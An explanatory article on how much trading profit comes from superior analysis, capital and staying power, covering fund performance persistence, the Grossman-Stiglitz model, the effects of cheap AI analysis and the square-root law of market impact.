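# Returns to superior analysis and returns to capital and staying power in financial markets

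## What are returns to analysis, to capital and to staying power?

The return to analysis is the extra profit traders make by judging better than others what a share, a bond or a currency is worth. The return to capital is the extra profit they make by having more money to invest, and the return to staying power is the extra profit they make by being able to hold a position through losses that would force someone else to sell.

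Most successful investors have some analytical skill, some capital and some staying power, so it is hard to tell which produced their returns. A pension fund choosing a manager needs to know, because it pays for analysis and may be getting something else. This also matters for the claim that a very capable AI would quickly grow rich by trading. According to Nikulina's *Financial markets offer fastest profits for superhuman AI, Ethan Mollick notes*, Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, thinks superhuman AI would make large profits most easily in financial markets.

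### The basic terms

*Edge* is the profit a trader can expect on a trade, before costs, from having better information or judgment than the market price reflects. If a share sells for $100 and an analyst correctly judges it to be worth $102, buying it has an edge of 2%. *Alpha* is a portfolio's return above what an investor without skill would have earned by taking the same risks. A fund that makes 12% in a year when an index fund with the same risks makes 9% has an alpha of 3 percentage points. Unlike edge, alpha is measured from actual results, so a single year of it may be luck. Much of the argument about skill arises because outsiders see only the alpha and have to guess at the edge.

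A *hedge fund* is a private pool of money, mostly from institutions and wealthy people, that can borrow and bet on falling prices. A university endowment might give one $50 million to invest and pay it a yearly fee plus a share of any profit. To bet on a fall, the fund takes a *short position*. It might borrow a share, sell it for $100, buy it back at $80, return it and keep the $20, less a fee to the lender. If the price rises to $150 instead, the fund loses $50, and there is no limit to how much it could lose.

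*Leverage* is total positions divided by the trader's own capital. A fund with $100 of its own and $300 of borrowed money holds $400 of positions, so its leverage is 4x. Lenders protect themselves by requiring *margin*, a cushion of the borrower's own money. Suppose this cushion must be at least 20% of the positions. If prices fall 10%, the positions are worth $360 and the fund still owes $300, so its cushion is $60, or just under 17% of the positions. The lender then makes a *margin call*, a demand for more collateral, and a fund with no spare cash has to sell $60 of its positions to get back to 20%. If prices then return to where they started, the fund ends with about $93 instead of $100, although its view of the price was as good as before.

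*Liquidity* is how much a trader can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. An order for $10 million of shares in one of the largest American companies barely moves the price, while the same order in a small mining company could move it by several percent. *Drawdown* is the fall in a fund's value from its last peak. A fund that rises from $100 to $150 and then falls to $120 is in a 20% drawdown, even though its earliest investors are still ahead. *Staying power* is the ability to hold on through a drawdown without lenders, investors or rules forcing a sale.

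### An identity for trading profit

A simple piece of accounting ties these terms together:

$$\text{dollar profit} = \text{capital} \times (\text{market return} + \text{leverage} \times \text{edge}) - \text{costs}$$

The trader earns this every year they survive. Edge here means expected yearly profit as a share of positions, so the result is also an average, and actual results will vary with luck. The market return is counted only once because the formula assumes that a trader who borrows offsets the extra market exposure, for instance by shorting an index. Costs include interest, commissions, data and salaries.

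Suppose a small trader has $1 million and an edge of 20%, and a large fund has $1 billion and an edge of 1%. Neither borrows, the market returns 7%, and we ignore costs for now.

| | Small trader | Large fund |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $1 million | $1 billion |
| Edge | 20% | 1% |
| Percentage return | 27% | 8% |
| Dollar profit | $270,000 | $80 million |
| Part of the profit that comes from edge | $200,000 | $10 million |

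The small trader earns a much higher percentage return, but the fund makes about 300 times as much money. The fund's profit from edge alone is 50 times the trader's. Of the fund's $80 million profit, $70 million is what anyone with a billion dollars in an index fund would have made.

Capital and edge multiply each other, which makes them hard to rank. One more percentage point of edge earns the small trader $10,000 a year and the fund $10 million. A fund can therefore sensibly pay millions for an analyst who improves its returns by a fraction of a point, and a gifted analyst has good reason to work for people with money. Fixed costs also favor the fund. A $300,000 data subscription wipes out the small trader's whole profit but costs the fund 0.03% of its capital.

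Raising one term of the formula can also lower another. Edge tends to shrink as positions grow, because large orders move the price against whoever places them. Leverage raises the yearly profit but can reduce the number of years. At 4x leverage, an edge of 1% adds 4% to the return on capital, but a 25% fall in the value of the positions wipes out the capital.

### One trader's alpha is another's loss

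The money an investor makes from an edge has to come from someone. The economist William Sharpe showed this in 1991 with a simple argument, which Pedersen (2018) quotes and partly disputes in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*. Sharpe defines a passive investor as one who holds every security in the market in proportion to its total value, and everyone else as active. Passive investors earn the market return before costs. The market return is also the weighted average of what passive and active investors earn, so active investors as a group must earn the market return too. They earn less after paying for research and trading.

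Suppose passive investors hold $40 billion of a $100 billion market, active investors hold the other $60 billion, and the market rises by 10%. The passive holdings are now worth $44 billion, which leaves $66 billion for the active investors, also a gain of 10%. If a skilled minority of the active investors started with $20 billion and made 13%, the rest went from $40 billion to $43.4 billion, a gain of 8.5%. The skilled group made $600 million more than it would have at the market's 10% return, and the other active investors made $600 million less. *Why Active Investing Is a Negative Sum Game*, from the fund company Dimensional, explains the same transfer by noting that when skilled investors own more than their share of an underpriced stock, other active investors must own less than theirs.

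This limits total trading profits. A new trader with better analysis earns alpha at someone else's expense and does not increase the total. But the losers need not be rival experts. As Pedersen notes, Sharpe's active group includes naive buyers of glamorous shares, pension funds that hedge their obligations, and central banks that intervene in currency markets. They trade for reasons other than beating the market, and informed traders can profit from them year after year.

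Pedersen's own objection is that Sharpe's equality holds if the set of securities never changes, but in practice it changes all the time. Companies issue new shares and buy back old ones, and index providers add and drop companies, so a passive investor has to trade to stay passive. Someone who bought the whole American stock market in 1926 and never traded again would have owned only about 60% of it ten years later. To keep holding the whole market from 1926 to 2015, an investor would have had to turn over an average of 7.6% of the portfolio a year by Pedersen's broadest count, or 5.3% excluding mergers and other changes that may not require a trade.

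Active investors can take the other side of those trades at better prices. New listings make up about 1.2% of the market each year and have typically sold at a discount of 10 to 20%. Passive investors who buy afterwards, without the discount, lose roughly 0.18 percentage points a year. Pedersen also cites an estimate that index changes cost index funds at least 0.21 to 0.28 percentage points a year on the S&P 500, which covers large American companies, and 0.38 to 0.77 on the Russell 2000, which covers small ones.

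Pedersen is a principal at AQR, a firm that sells active management, so he has a stake in the answer. The correction is still sound, but it is small. In the $100 billion market above, a cost of 0.25% on the passive holdings would give active investors $100 million a year, or about 0.17% on their $60 billion. That would help pay for research, but it could supply a 20% edge to only a very few of them.

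### Why analysis must earn something

Sharpe's arithmetic does not determine how much skilled investors can gain at the expense of others. Grossman and Stiglitz's *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) gives a reason why this amount cannot be zero and why competition reduces it.

Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that a market settles at an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", with prices wrong by just enough to pay for the research that corrects them. If prices reflected everything that anyone could find out, a trader who paid for research would do no better than one who merely looked at the price, so nobody would pay for it. But if nobody did research, prices would not reflect what research could reveal, and the first trader to do some would profit handsomely.

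Their model has a safe asset and a risky one. Anyone who pays a cost *c* can learn part of the risky asset's return, but nobody can know the rest in advance. Traders who do not pay see only the price and try to infer from it what the others have learned. They cannot do so exactly because the supply of the asset also varies at random, so a high price may reflect either good news or low supply. Economists call this random variation noise.

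As more traders pay for the research, their advantage shrinks for two reasons. Their orders push more of the news into the price, where others can read it for free. There are also fewer uninformed traders left to profit from. Traders keep switching until those who pay are, after the cost, exactly as well off as those who do not. If *a* stands for how strongly traders dislike risk, and some but not all of them do research, the balance holds when

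$$e^{ac} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(\text{return} \mid \text{price})}{\text{Var}(\text{return} \mid \text{research})}}$$

The right-hand side compares the uncertainty left for a trader who sees only the price with that left for one who has done the research. So the size of the informational advantage depends on what it costs to get. When *ac* is 0.05, the uninformed trader faces about 5% more uncertainty than the informed one. If the cost falls by four-fifths, the gap drops to about 1%.

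When more people trade for reasons unrelated to an asset's value, the added noise draws in just enough analysts to keep prices as informative as before. The market can therefore support more analysts, but the gap does not widen and no analyst is better off.

Nobody in the model comes out ahead after paying for research, because everyone faces the same cost. Real traders differ in their costs and skill. The marginal trader, the last one who finds research worthwhile, roughly breaks even. A trader who can do the same research more cheaply, or better research for the same money, keeps the difference, which can be large.

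The Grossman and Stiglitz model explains little about returns to capital because it assumes a form of risk aversion under which a trader's demand for the risky asset does not depend on wealth. Rich and poor traders with the same information therefore place the same bet. *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (2026) instead assumes that willingness to bear risk grows in proportion to wealth. Prices then only partly reveal private information, even without noise, and information keeps a positive value however many traders have it. This removes the original paradox, and the conclusion that analysis must earn something no longer depends on random trades.

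### When analysis becomes cheap

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, when research gets cheaper, more traders do it, prices become more informative, and an informed trader gains less over an uninformed one. Everyone does the research once its cost falls below a certain level, which is still above zero. They then hold nearly the same beliefs and have little reason to trade, so the market becomes thin. A trader who gets cheap analysis before the others should do very well from it for a while, but most of the gain disappears once the others have it too.

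Language models have made one kind of analysis, reading public text, much cheaper. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) studied a strategy that trades on GPT-4's reading of news and found that its returns declined as use of language models spread. This decline, measured in real market data, fits the theory, though other changes over the same years could have contributed. *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (2026) concludes from Grossman and Stiglitz that a model creates value for its owner only if it cuts the cost of turning public text into usable probabilities by more than rivals' methods do.

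Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, measured the decline in simulated markets. As other traders upgraded to a stronger forecasting algorithm, the benefit of upgrading fell by more than half in a mathematical model and by 44% in a market of trained neural networks, though it remained positive. Shimao also found, unlike in the 1980 model, that traders with better forecasts from public records gave less weight to their own private observations. In one calculation, prices reflected private news about 16% less precisely than before. Cheap analysis of public documents may therefore make prices worse at reflecting facts that are not in the documents.

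The prediction of thin markets depends on traders coming to think alike, and simulations show some sign of that too. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) found that the behaviour of language-model traders became more correlated as the models became more capable.

However, some parts of analysis remain expensive even when software is cheap. In Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds*, published in November 2026, Amadeo Alentorn of Jupiter Asset Management says that working at the cutting edge still takes huge investment, and that "money cannot buy" the firm's own records, which help it estimate what tomorrow's trades will cost. Alentorn heads a $30 billion business, so he may be inclined to think that newcomers face high barriers. Still, his account roughly fits the theory that profit moves to whatever remains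 scarce, since some of what remains scarce takes capital to acquire.

In the extreme case, everyone has equally good advice. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument from another essay that all investors would then earn the same rate of return, so existing fortunes would grow in step. In the profit identity, everyone's edge would be zero, and profit would equal capital times the market return.

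### Three yardsticks

Whether analysis or capital matters more depends on the measure used, and three recur in the evidence: percentage return, dollars earned, and growth of wealth over time. The same fund can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a fund might make 30% on $10 million in one year, attract new investors as a result, and lose 2% on $1 billion the next. Its average yearly return would be 14%, but it would have lost its investors $17 million overall.

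Growth of wealth differs from both, because gains and losses compound. A trader who makes 50% one year and loses 40% the next has an average return of 5% but 10% less money than at the start. Over a long enough period, compounding can also strongly favour skill. If the small trader and the large fund from the table each reinvest everything, and we ignore the market return and costs, the trader's yearly profit catches up with the fund's after about 23 years and the trader's wealth after about 40. This assumes that the trader's 20% edge works as well on the roughly $1.5 billion the trader has by then as it did on $1 million.

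## Do investors who beat the market keep beating it?

The small trader in that example overtakes the large fund only if the 20% edge lasts for decades. An edge may fade, and what looks like an edge may be a few years of luck. Economists test for luck by looking for *persistence*, the tendency of investors who did well in one period to do well in the next. Good luck in one year doesn't make good luck more likely the next, so if last year's winners win again more often than chance would predict, something besides luck must be helping them.

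Most of the evidence comes from mutual funds, which pool money from the public and have to publish their returns. Winning funds repeat only a little more often than chance would predict, and costs and investment style explain much of that small excess. This does not rule out skill, because fund returns are so noisy that even valuable skill would make winners only slightly more likely to repeat.

### How long it takes to recognize skill

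A fund's *information ratio* is its average yearly alpha divided by the yearly variation in that alpha. Suppose a fund beats its benchmark by 2 percentage points in an average year, and a typical year lands 4 points above or below that average. Its information ratio is 0.5, which most professional managers would be pleased with. To judge whether such a record could be luck, statisticians calculate a *t-statistic*, which compares the average with the uncertainty about it. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of years, so

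$$t \approx \text{information ratio} \times \sqrt{\text{years}}$$

A common standard for evidence of skill is a t-statistic of 2, which a fund with no skill exceeds by luck about one time in 40. The fund above needs 16 years to reach that standard. A fund with a ratio of 1 needs four years, and one with a ratio of 0.2 needs 100 years.

Even after 16 years, half of all funds with a true ratio of 0.5 will still be short of 2 because their luck was worse than average. It takes 36 years for about five in six of them to reach 2, and few managers stay in one job that long. Measuring returns daily instead of yearly helps little, because the precision of an average return depends mainly on how long the record is.

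Skill is much easier to prove in fast trading than in choosing shares to hold for years, because fast traders make more bets. A trader who wins 51% of even-money bets needs about 10,000 of them to reach a t-statistic of 2. That takes 500 years at 20 bets a year and ten weeks at 200 a day.

With so many funds, some will also have good records by luck. Among 1,000 funds without any skill, about 23 will have a t-statistic above 2, and those are the ones likely to advertise their records. Persistence tests partly avoid this problem by following all of last period's winners as a group. They can show that some funds in the group are skilled long before anyone can tell which ones.

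### Funds that disappear

When a fund company closes a bad fund or merges it into a better one, many databases drop the bad fund's record. The average return of the remaining funds is then too high, an error known as survivorship bias. If ten funds return 8% on average and a database drops the worst three, which averaged 2%, the average rises to 10.6%.

Survivorship bias can also make lucky returns appear to persist. Many of last year's best funds took large risks. If those that do badly this year drop out of the data, most of the ones that remain will be funds that did well in both years.

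Carhart (1997), in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, studied 1,892 American stock funds, 582 of which had closed by the end of 1993. The closed funds were smaller than the survivors and charged more, 1.44% a year against 1.07%. Bad funds still close more often than good ones. Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, found that 23% of the worst-performing quarter of American stock funds in 2015–2020 closed or merged in the next five years, against 10% of the best-performing quarter. Both studies keep these funds in their samples.

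### From Jensen to Carhart

The usual way to measure alpha goes back to Jensen (1968), in *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945-1964*. Jensen estimated this equation for each of 115 funds:

$$R_{\text{fund}} - R_{\text{safe}} = \alpha + \beta\,(R_{\text{market}} - R_{\text{safe}}) + \text{luck}$$

β measures how strongly the fund moves with the market. The average β was 0.84, so when the market beat the safe interest rate by 10 percentage points, a typical fund should have beaten the safe rate by 8.4 points. Alpha is the fund's average return beyond that.

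The average alpha was −1.1% a year after expenses, and only 39 of the 115 funds had a positive alpha. When Jensen added back all expenses except brokerage commissions, the average was still −0.4%. Three funds had significantly positive alphas, where chance alone would have produced five or six. The sample included only funds with complete data for 1955–1964, and leaving out funds that had closed should have made the results look better.

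This is good evidence that the typical fund was not worth its costs, but weaker evidence that no fund had skill. The Pioneer Fund, for example, had an alpha of 2.3% a year over 20 years, with a t-statistic of 1.34. At that rate, the t-statistic would have taken about 45 years to reach 2.

Later researchers compared groups of funds and did find persistence. Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser described a "hot hands" effect in the early 1990s and estimated that an investor could have used it to earn a risk-adjusted 10% a year. Carhart then investigated its cause. For each January from 1963 to 1993, he sorted all funds into ten groups by their return in the previous year. The best group had beaten the worst by about 24 percentage points that year, and beat it by about 8 points in the following year.

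| Source of the 8-point gap | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Size, value and momentum of the shares held | 4.6 |
| Fund expenses | 0.7 |
| Trading costs | 1.0 |
| Unexplained | 1.7 |

*Momentum* is the tendency of shares that rose over the past year to keep rising for a while. A fund that has just had a good year usually owns many such shares, often by accident, and if it keeps them it will probably have another good year. Funds that seemed to pursue momentum on purpose did no better, apparently because their trading costs used up the gains. More than 80% of the funds in the best-performing group one year were no longer in it the next.

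Nearly all of the unexplained part came from the worst tenth of funds doing even worse than the next-worst tenth, so persistence was clearest among the poorest performers. The worst tenth charged 1.92% a year and lagged by about twice their expenses and trading costs.

Carhart also ranked funds by their alpha over three years, which should be a better guide to skill. The best tenth went on to earn an alpha of about 0.02% a month after costs, which is indistinguishable from zero. Carhart saw this as only "very slight evidence" of skill. But a fund with zero alpha after research and trading costs must have had a positive alpha before them, and Carhart interprets the result to mean that the top funds did earn back their costs.

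Even the persistence that momentum explains has since faded. In *Did Mutual Fund Return Persistence Persist?*, Choi and Zhao (2021) reproduced Carhart's results for 1963–1993 but found no significant persistence in 1994–2018. They attribute the change partly to lower returns on the styles that past winners favored.

### Counting the lucky

*False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Barras, Scaillet and Wermers, 2010) estimates how many funds in a large group are skilled, without trying to identify which ones. It does this by calculating how many good records luck alone should produce.

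Their method uses each fund's *p-value*, the probability that a fund with zero alpha would show a result at least as extreme as that fund's. The p-values of zero-alpha funds spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of funds with truly good or bad alpha bunch near 0. Suppose 300 of 1,000 funds have p-values above 0.6. Almost all of these must be zero-alpha funds, and they should make up 40% of all zero-alpha funds, so there are about 750 in total. If we call a p-value below 0.1 significant, about 75 of the 750 will pass by luck, half with good records and half with bad ones. If 40 funds have significantly good records, about 37 or 38 of them were probably lucky.

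Barras and colleagues found that 75% of American stock funds had zero alpha after expenses. They counted a fund as skilled only if some of the benefit reached its investors, so a manager who beats the market by 1% and charges 1% has zero alpha and does not count. A significant share of funds were skilled before 1996, but almost none were by 2006. LeCompte's *Filtering the Luck Out of Mutual Fund Performance Data* reports figures from a 2008 draft of the study, which covered 2,076 funds from 1975 to 2006. The estimated share of skilled funds fell from 14.4% in 1989 to 0.6% in 2006, though about 9.6% of funds still had a positive alpha before expenses.

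The method often misses skill when returns are noisy. In simulations, Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019, *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*) found that it classified 65% of funds with true alphas of plus or minus 2% as having none. On a $1 billion fund, an alpha of 2% is worth $20 million a year. Barras, Scaillet and Wermers replied that the error is much smaller with other reasonable settings and a longer sample. Their estimate of 0.6% is still probably an underestimate.

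In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Fama and French (2010) simulated the range of returns that funds would have if no manager had skill. They subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its returns, which set its true alpha to zero, and then drew months at random to create 10,000 alternative histories. After expenses, few real funds did better than the luckiest funds in these histories. Before expenses, the best real funds did better, and the worst did worse, than luck could explain. A spread in true alpha of about 1.25 percentage points a year between funds fitted the results well. So some managers seem to pick better stocks than others, but few do it well enough to cover their fees.

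### The newest figures

Only one in four active American funds survived and beat their passive rivals over the ten years to June 2026, according to a Morningstar study described in InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (2026).

The best-known regular test of persistence is by Ganti and colleagues for S&P Dow Jones Indices. S&P earns fees from index funds, so it gains when investors give up on active managers. The test counts how many of the funds in the top half of their category in 2021 stayed there in all of the next four years. If each year were a coin toss, 6.25% of them would have stayed.

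| Category | Funds in the top half in 2021 | Stayed there through 2025 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 334 | 15 (4.5%) | 21 |
| Medium-sized companies | 122 | 10 (8.2%) | 8 |
| Small companies | 246 | 24 (9.8%) | 15 |
| Mixed sizes | 244 | 16 (6.6%) | 15 |
| All American stock funds | 1,010 | 80 (7.9%) | 63 |

Ganti and colleagues emphasize that large-company funds did worse than chance, and call this evidence that success usually comes from luck. But the shortfall, 15 funds instead of the expected 21, is well within the range of chance, and every other category did at least slightly better than chance would predict. They also report that no fund stayed in the top quarter for all five years, except among small-company funds. Chance alone would have kept only about two of the 505 funds in the top quarter for that long.

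The yearly figures for large-company funds cast more doubt on the test. Of the funds in the top half in 2021, 59% stayed there in 2022, but only 7% stayed through 2023. If each fund's luck had been independent, about 29% should have remained. Most fell together, presumably because they owned similar shares that went out of favor. The results can swing just as far in the other direction. Of the large-company funds in the top half in 2023, 49% stayed there for two more years, about twice what chance would give. Di Gioia, Ganti and Malinowski's *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2024* reports a figure of 9% for the funds in the top half in 2022.

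Fund rankings do not persist over five-year periods either. Among small-company funds in the best quarter for 2015–2020, 58% were in the worst quarter for 2020–2025, while none of the funds that had been in the worst quarter stayed there. Neither independent luck nor skill would produce such a reversal. A more likely reason is that managers kept to their investment styles while the styles that did well changed. Among all American stock funds, 30.2% of the winners of the earlier five years were in the top half in the later five, compared with 29.2% of the losers, so investors gained almost nothing by choosing a fund on its five-year record.

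European winners repeated somewhat more often. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Europe Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* found that 16% of stock funds in the top half in 2021 stayed there through 2025, compared with the same 6% expected by chance. Morningstar's *Past Performance Is Still Not a Promise* found that of the 1,212 active European funds in the top fifth of their category in 2022, only 35 stayed there for the next three years. That is 2.9%, more than three times the 0.8% expected by chance.

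Over Morningstar's whole period, 2010 to 2025, 25.0% of top-fifth funds stayed there the next year, compared with about 20% expected by chance. Almost as many, 24.6%, fell to the bottom fifth or disappeared. As in Carhart's study, bottom-fifth funds were more consistent than top-fifth funds. Morningstar's *Should You Buy Last Year's Best-Performing Fund?* reports that 34.9% of bottom-fifth funds stayed there or disappeared, and 17.8% rose to the top fifth.

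Fees explain part of the pattern. Among the cheapest fifth of stock funds, 25.9% of top performers stayed at the top for another year, compared with 18.1% among the most expensive fifth. Momentum explains another part, since winners repeated more often when momentum shares did well. Among bond funds, the cause was often risk. Funds holding the highest-yielding bonds were about 15 percentage points more likely to stay at the top than funds holding the lowest-yielding ones. Risky bonds pay more interest in most years, so a manager who buys them can look skilled until borrowers start to default.

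In *Skill and Efficiency in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry*, Oh and Patton (2026) split the alpha of each of 4,853 American stock funds from 1999 to 2023 into two parts. *Efficiency* is how much of the normal reward for a risk the fund collects. Before costs, full exposure to the stock market earned 8.8% a year above the safe rate in this period, but funds collected only 6.9% because of trading and running costs. *Skill* is the part of alpha unrelated to such risks, so it is the closer match to a return on analysis.

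Skill hardly persisted. A fund with 1 percentage point more skill than average in one year had only 0.05 points more in the next. The figure was 0.13 for efficiency and 0.10 for alpha as a whole. An investor who picks a fund whose alpha was 5 points above average last year can therefore expect about half a point above average this year, more of it from low costs than from skill.

About 30% of the funds had significantly positive skill over their whole lives, where luck alone should produce about 5%. Only 7.8% had a significantly positive alpha, because 64% were significantly inefficient. The split between skill and inefficiency depends on how well the model measures the reward for risk, and any reward it misses would count as skill. If these figures are right, many managers have some insight but lose the gains from it in running the fund.

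### Why skilled managers may not repeat

Noise alone could hide a good deal of skill. Suppose that true alpha never changes, that it varies between funds by 1.25 percentage points, as Fama and French estimated, and that luck moves each fund's result by 5 points a year. The correlation between one year's alpha and the next is then

$$\frac{1.25^2}{1.25^2 + 5^2} \approx 0.06$$

This is close to what Oh and Patton found for skill, although in this example every manager's skill is permanent. A fund in the top half would have about a 52% chance of being there again the next year. Yet the skill of a moderately above-average manager, with an alpha of 1.25% on $10 billion, would be worth $125 million a year. Persistence this weak barely helps predict next year's percentage return, but it can accompany very large dollar profits.

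Noise alone does not fully explain the lack of clear persistence, however. In the same example, averaging results over five years should raise the correlation to about 0.24, and about 58% of the better half should then finish in the better half again. The American five-year results show no pattern that clear, although the swings in style could have hidden it.

Fees and costs also hide skill, because most persistence studies measure the returns investors receive. Wermers found that the shares held by American mutual funds beat the market by 1.3% a year, while the funds' investors trailed it by 1%. Expenses and trading costs accounted for 1.6 points of the difference, and the rest came from cash and bonds, which earned less than shares. A manager who can beat the market has little reason to pass the gains on to investors. The manager can raise fees or, as the economists Berk and Green argue,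 accept new money until the fund is too large to do better than its rivals.

Still, professional managers can trail the market even before fees. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025* reports that, before fees, 67% of the professionally managed accounts that large institutions hold in large American companies trailed the S&P 500 in 2025. This is a single year in which a few giant companies led the market, so it may be unrepresentative.

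Competition can also keep good managers from standing out. Because traders earn alpha at other traders' expense, a manager who improves only as fast as everyone else gains nothing. *Scale and Skill in Active Management* found that American fund managers did become more skilled over time, but that the industry's growth canceled the benefit by making the market harder to beat.

Evidence from other countries supports this explanation. In *What determines fund performance persistence?*, Ferreira, Keswani and colleagues (2019) studied funds in 27 countries and found significant persistence after fees in most of them, among both the best and the worst funds. In countries with more competitive fund industries, winners repeated less often and losers repeated more often. The United States has the oldest and largest fund industry, so its weak persistence may reflect competition more than a scarcity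 of skill.

Better measurement may also find more repeat winners. Mateus, Mateus and Todorovic compared American funds with peers of the same type and found winners that kept their lead for 36 months. In *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance*, Hu, Rohrer and Zhang (2025) linked lasting success to managers' ability to combine machine learning with human expertise. These results are promising, but researchers can rank funds in many ways, and some will work on past data by chance.

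### Where winners repeat more often

Mutual funds are also an odd place to look for the best traders. They rarely borrow much or bet on falling prices, and they have to accept money from the public. Traders with a large edge can earn more elsewhere. The most famous example of such a place is Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, which has long been closed to outside investors.

Hedge funds have more freedom than mutual funds, but their records are less reliable. They report to databases voluntarily and often stop when results turn bad. Some also own assets that seldom trade, so a single gain can show up in reported prices over several months and look like repeated success. Jagannathan, Malakhov and Novikov (2010), in *Do Hot Hands Exist among Hedge Fund Managers?*, corrected for these slow prices, compared each fund with others of its style, and estimated the results of funds that had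 left the database. They found significant persistence among the best funds and little among the worst, the opposite of what Carhart found.

*Only Winners in Tough Times Repeat* (Sun, Wang and Zheng, 2018) found that the hedge funds that did best while hedge funds in general were struggling beat those that did worst by about 7 percentage points over the next year, after adjusting for risk. Performance in good times didn't predict later performance, probably because anyone who takes more risk looks good when markets are rising.

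The strongest early evidence of persistence came from private equity firms, which buy whole companies, and venture capital firms, which back young ones. Both raise a new fund every few years. *Private Equity Performance* (Kaplan and Schoar, 2005) found that the average fund earned about as much as the S&P 500 after fees, but firms whose last fund did well tended to do well with the next.

Later data showed that this pattern is less useful to investors. A fund of this kind takes ten years or more to sell everything it has bought, so the firm usually asks for money for its next fund before anyone knows how the last one turned out. *Has Persistence Persisted in Private Equity?* (Harris, Jenkinson, Kaplan and Stucke, 2020) confirmed the pattern for final results. With only the information available to investors when the next fund was being raised, the pattern almost disappeared for firms that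 buy established companies but remained in venture capital.

Even in venture capital, repeated success need not come from better judgment. Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2020) found in *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* that early successes owed much to investing in the right places at the right times. Those successes then gave a firm access to better deals, since promising founders want well-known backers. A venture firm can therefore keep winning because it was once lucky. Someone trading shares on an exchange gets no such advantage from early luck, because the exchange offers everyone the same price.

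Day traders provide the closest thing to a clean test of trading skill. They buy and sell within the same day, and they trade so often that a year's record contains much more information than a mutual fund's. In *The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill*, Barber, Lee, Liu and Odean (2014) used the complete trading records of the Taiwanese stock market for 1992–2006, which avoids survivorship bias. They ranked day traders by their results each year and tracked their returns in the following year. The top 500 earned 0.61% a day on their trades before costs and 0.38% after costs. The lowest-ranked traders lost 0.12% a day before costs and 0.29% after.

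Luck could hardly explain a gap that large and regular, so some of these people could clearly predict prices over a few hours. But fewer than 1% of the hundreds of thousands of people who tried day trading in this market could reliably make money after costs. The winners earned far higher percentage returns than any mutual fund, but on much smaller sums. Someone who earns 0.38% on $100,000 of trades every working day makes about $95,000 a year. A mutual fund with $10 billion would gain more than that from an alpha of 0.001%.

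## How much money can a profitable strategy absorb?

The best day traders in Taiwan could not have kept earning 0.38% on their trades if they had traded billions of dollars, because their own orders would have moved prices against them. Economists call this effect *market impact*. Its total cost grows faster than the size of the order, so every strategy has a *capacity*, the amount of money beyond which its dollar profit stops growing.

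### The square-root law

A fund that wants to buy $10 million of a share usually splits the purchase into many small orders and spreads them over hours or days. On average, the whole purchase moves the price by about

$$\text{impact} \approx Y \times \sigma \times \sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}$$

Impact here is a fraction of the price. σ is the share's daily volatility, the size of a typical day's price movement. Q is the size of the whole order, V is the share's total daily trading volume, and Y is a number near 1.

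Suppose a share has a daily volatility of 2% and $1 billion of it trades each day. A $10 million order is 1% of the day's trading, so with Y at 1 it moves the price by 2% × √0.01, or 0.2%. A $40 million order moves it by 0.4%. If the buyer pays the full increase on every share, impact costs $20,000 on the smaller order and $160,000 on the larger one, so quadrupling the order multiplies the cost by eight.

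Trading more slowly seems to reduce price impact very little. According to *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026), an order of a given size has about the same impact whether it makes up 0.1% or 1% of all trading while it is being executed.

Funds and brokers supplied most of the early evidence from their own trading records, which may not be typical. Their estimates of the exponent, which is 0.5 for an exact square root, ranged from 0.4 to 0.7 across shares, futures, options and Bitcoin. In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) used much better data, which covered every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019 and included labels that let them follow each trading account. They treated an unbroken run of purchases or sales by one account within a day as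 a single large order, and fitted a separate curve for each heavily traded stock.

The average exponent across 2,299 curves was 0.489, with a typical deviation of 0.071. When Sato and Kanazawa simulated prices that followed an exact square root, their method also gave an average of 0.489, with a deviation of 0.062. The small differences from 0.5 therefore look like measurement error. The 1,293 most active traders had an average exponent of 0.493, so the law does not seem to depend much on who is trading or why. Y averaged 0.84 when Sato and Kanazawa measured volatility as the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices. If they had used the more usual standard deviation, Y would have been roughly 1.3.

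Newer tests support the square root, but their estimates of Y are less consistent. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, studied Apple shares over 178 trading days and estimated an exponent of 0.50, with an error range of 0.32 to 0.66. The data had no account labels, so Vasaikar had to guess which trades belonged together. The estimate of Y was 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for other people's trades that these groups probably included. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) found the same curve in European stock-index futures and Paris shares by assigning public trades to imaginary traders.

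The square-root law is less certain for very small and very large orders. *Order flow and price formation* (2021), a review, reports that the price impact of orders below about 0.05% of the day's volume is closer to proportional to their size, and that a logarithmic curve fits some data better than a square root. Most of the evidence is for orders below about 10% of daily volume, so applying the law to larger orders is extrapolation.

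Researchers also disagree on why the law holds. In one explanation, few people will sell near the current price and more will as it rises, so each further dollar of buying moves it less. *Diffusive in plain sight* (Bonart, 2026) starts instead from the fact that price changes are hard to predict. In this account, other traders exploit any steady drift that a large order causes, which cancels the drift. The remaining price movement grows with the square root of the number of trades, as in a random walk. Bouchaud and his co-authors, who work at the hedge fund Capital Fund Management, object that the other traders would have to recognize which anonymous trades came from the same buyer and when the buying began. Without an agreed cause, it is hard to know whether the law would hold for a trader much larger than those in the data.

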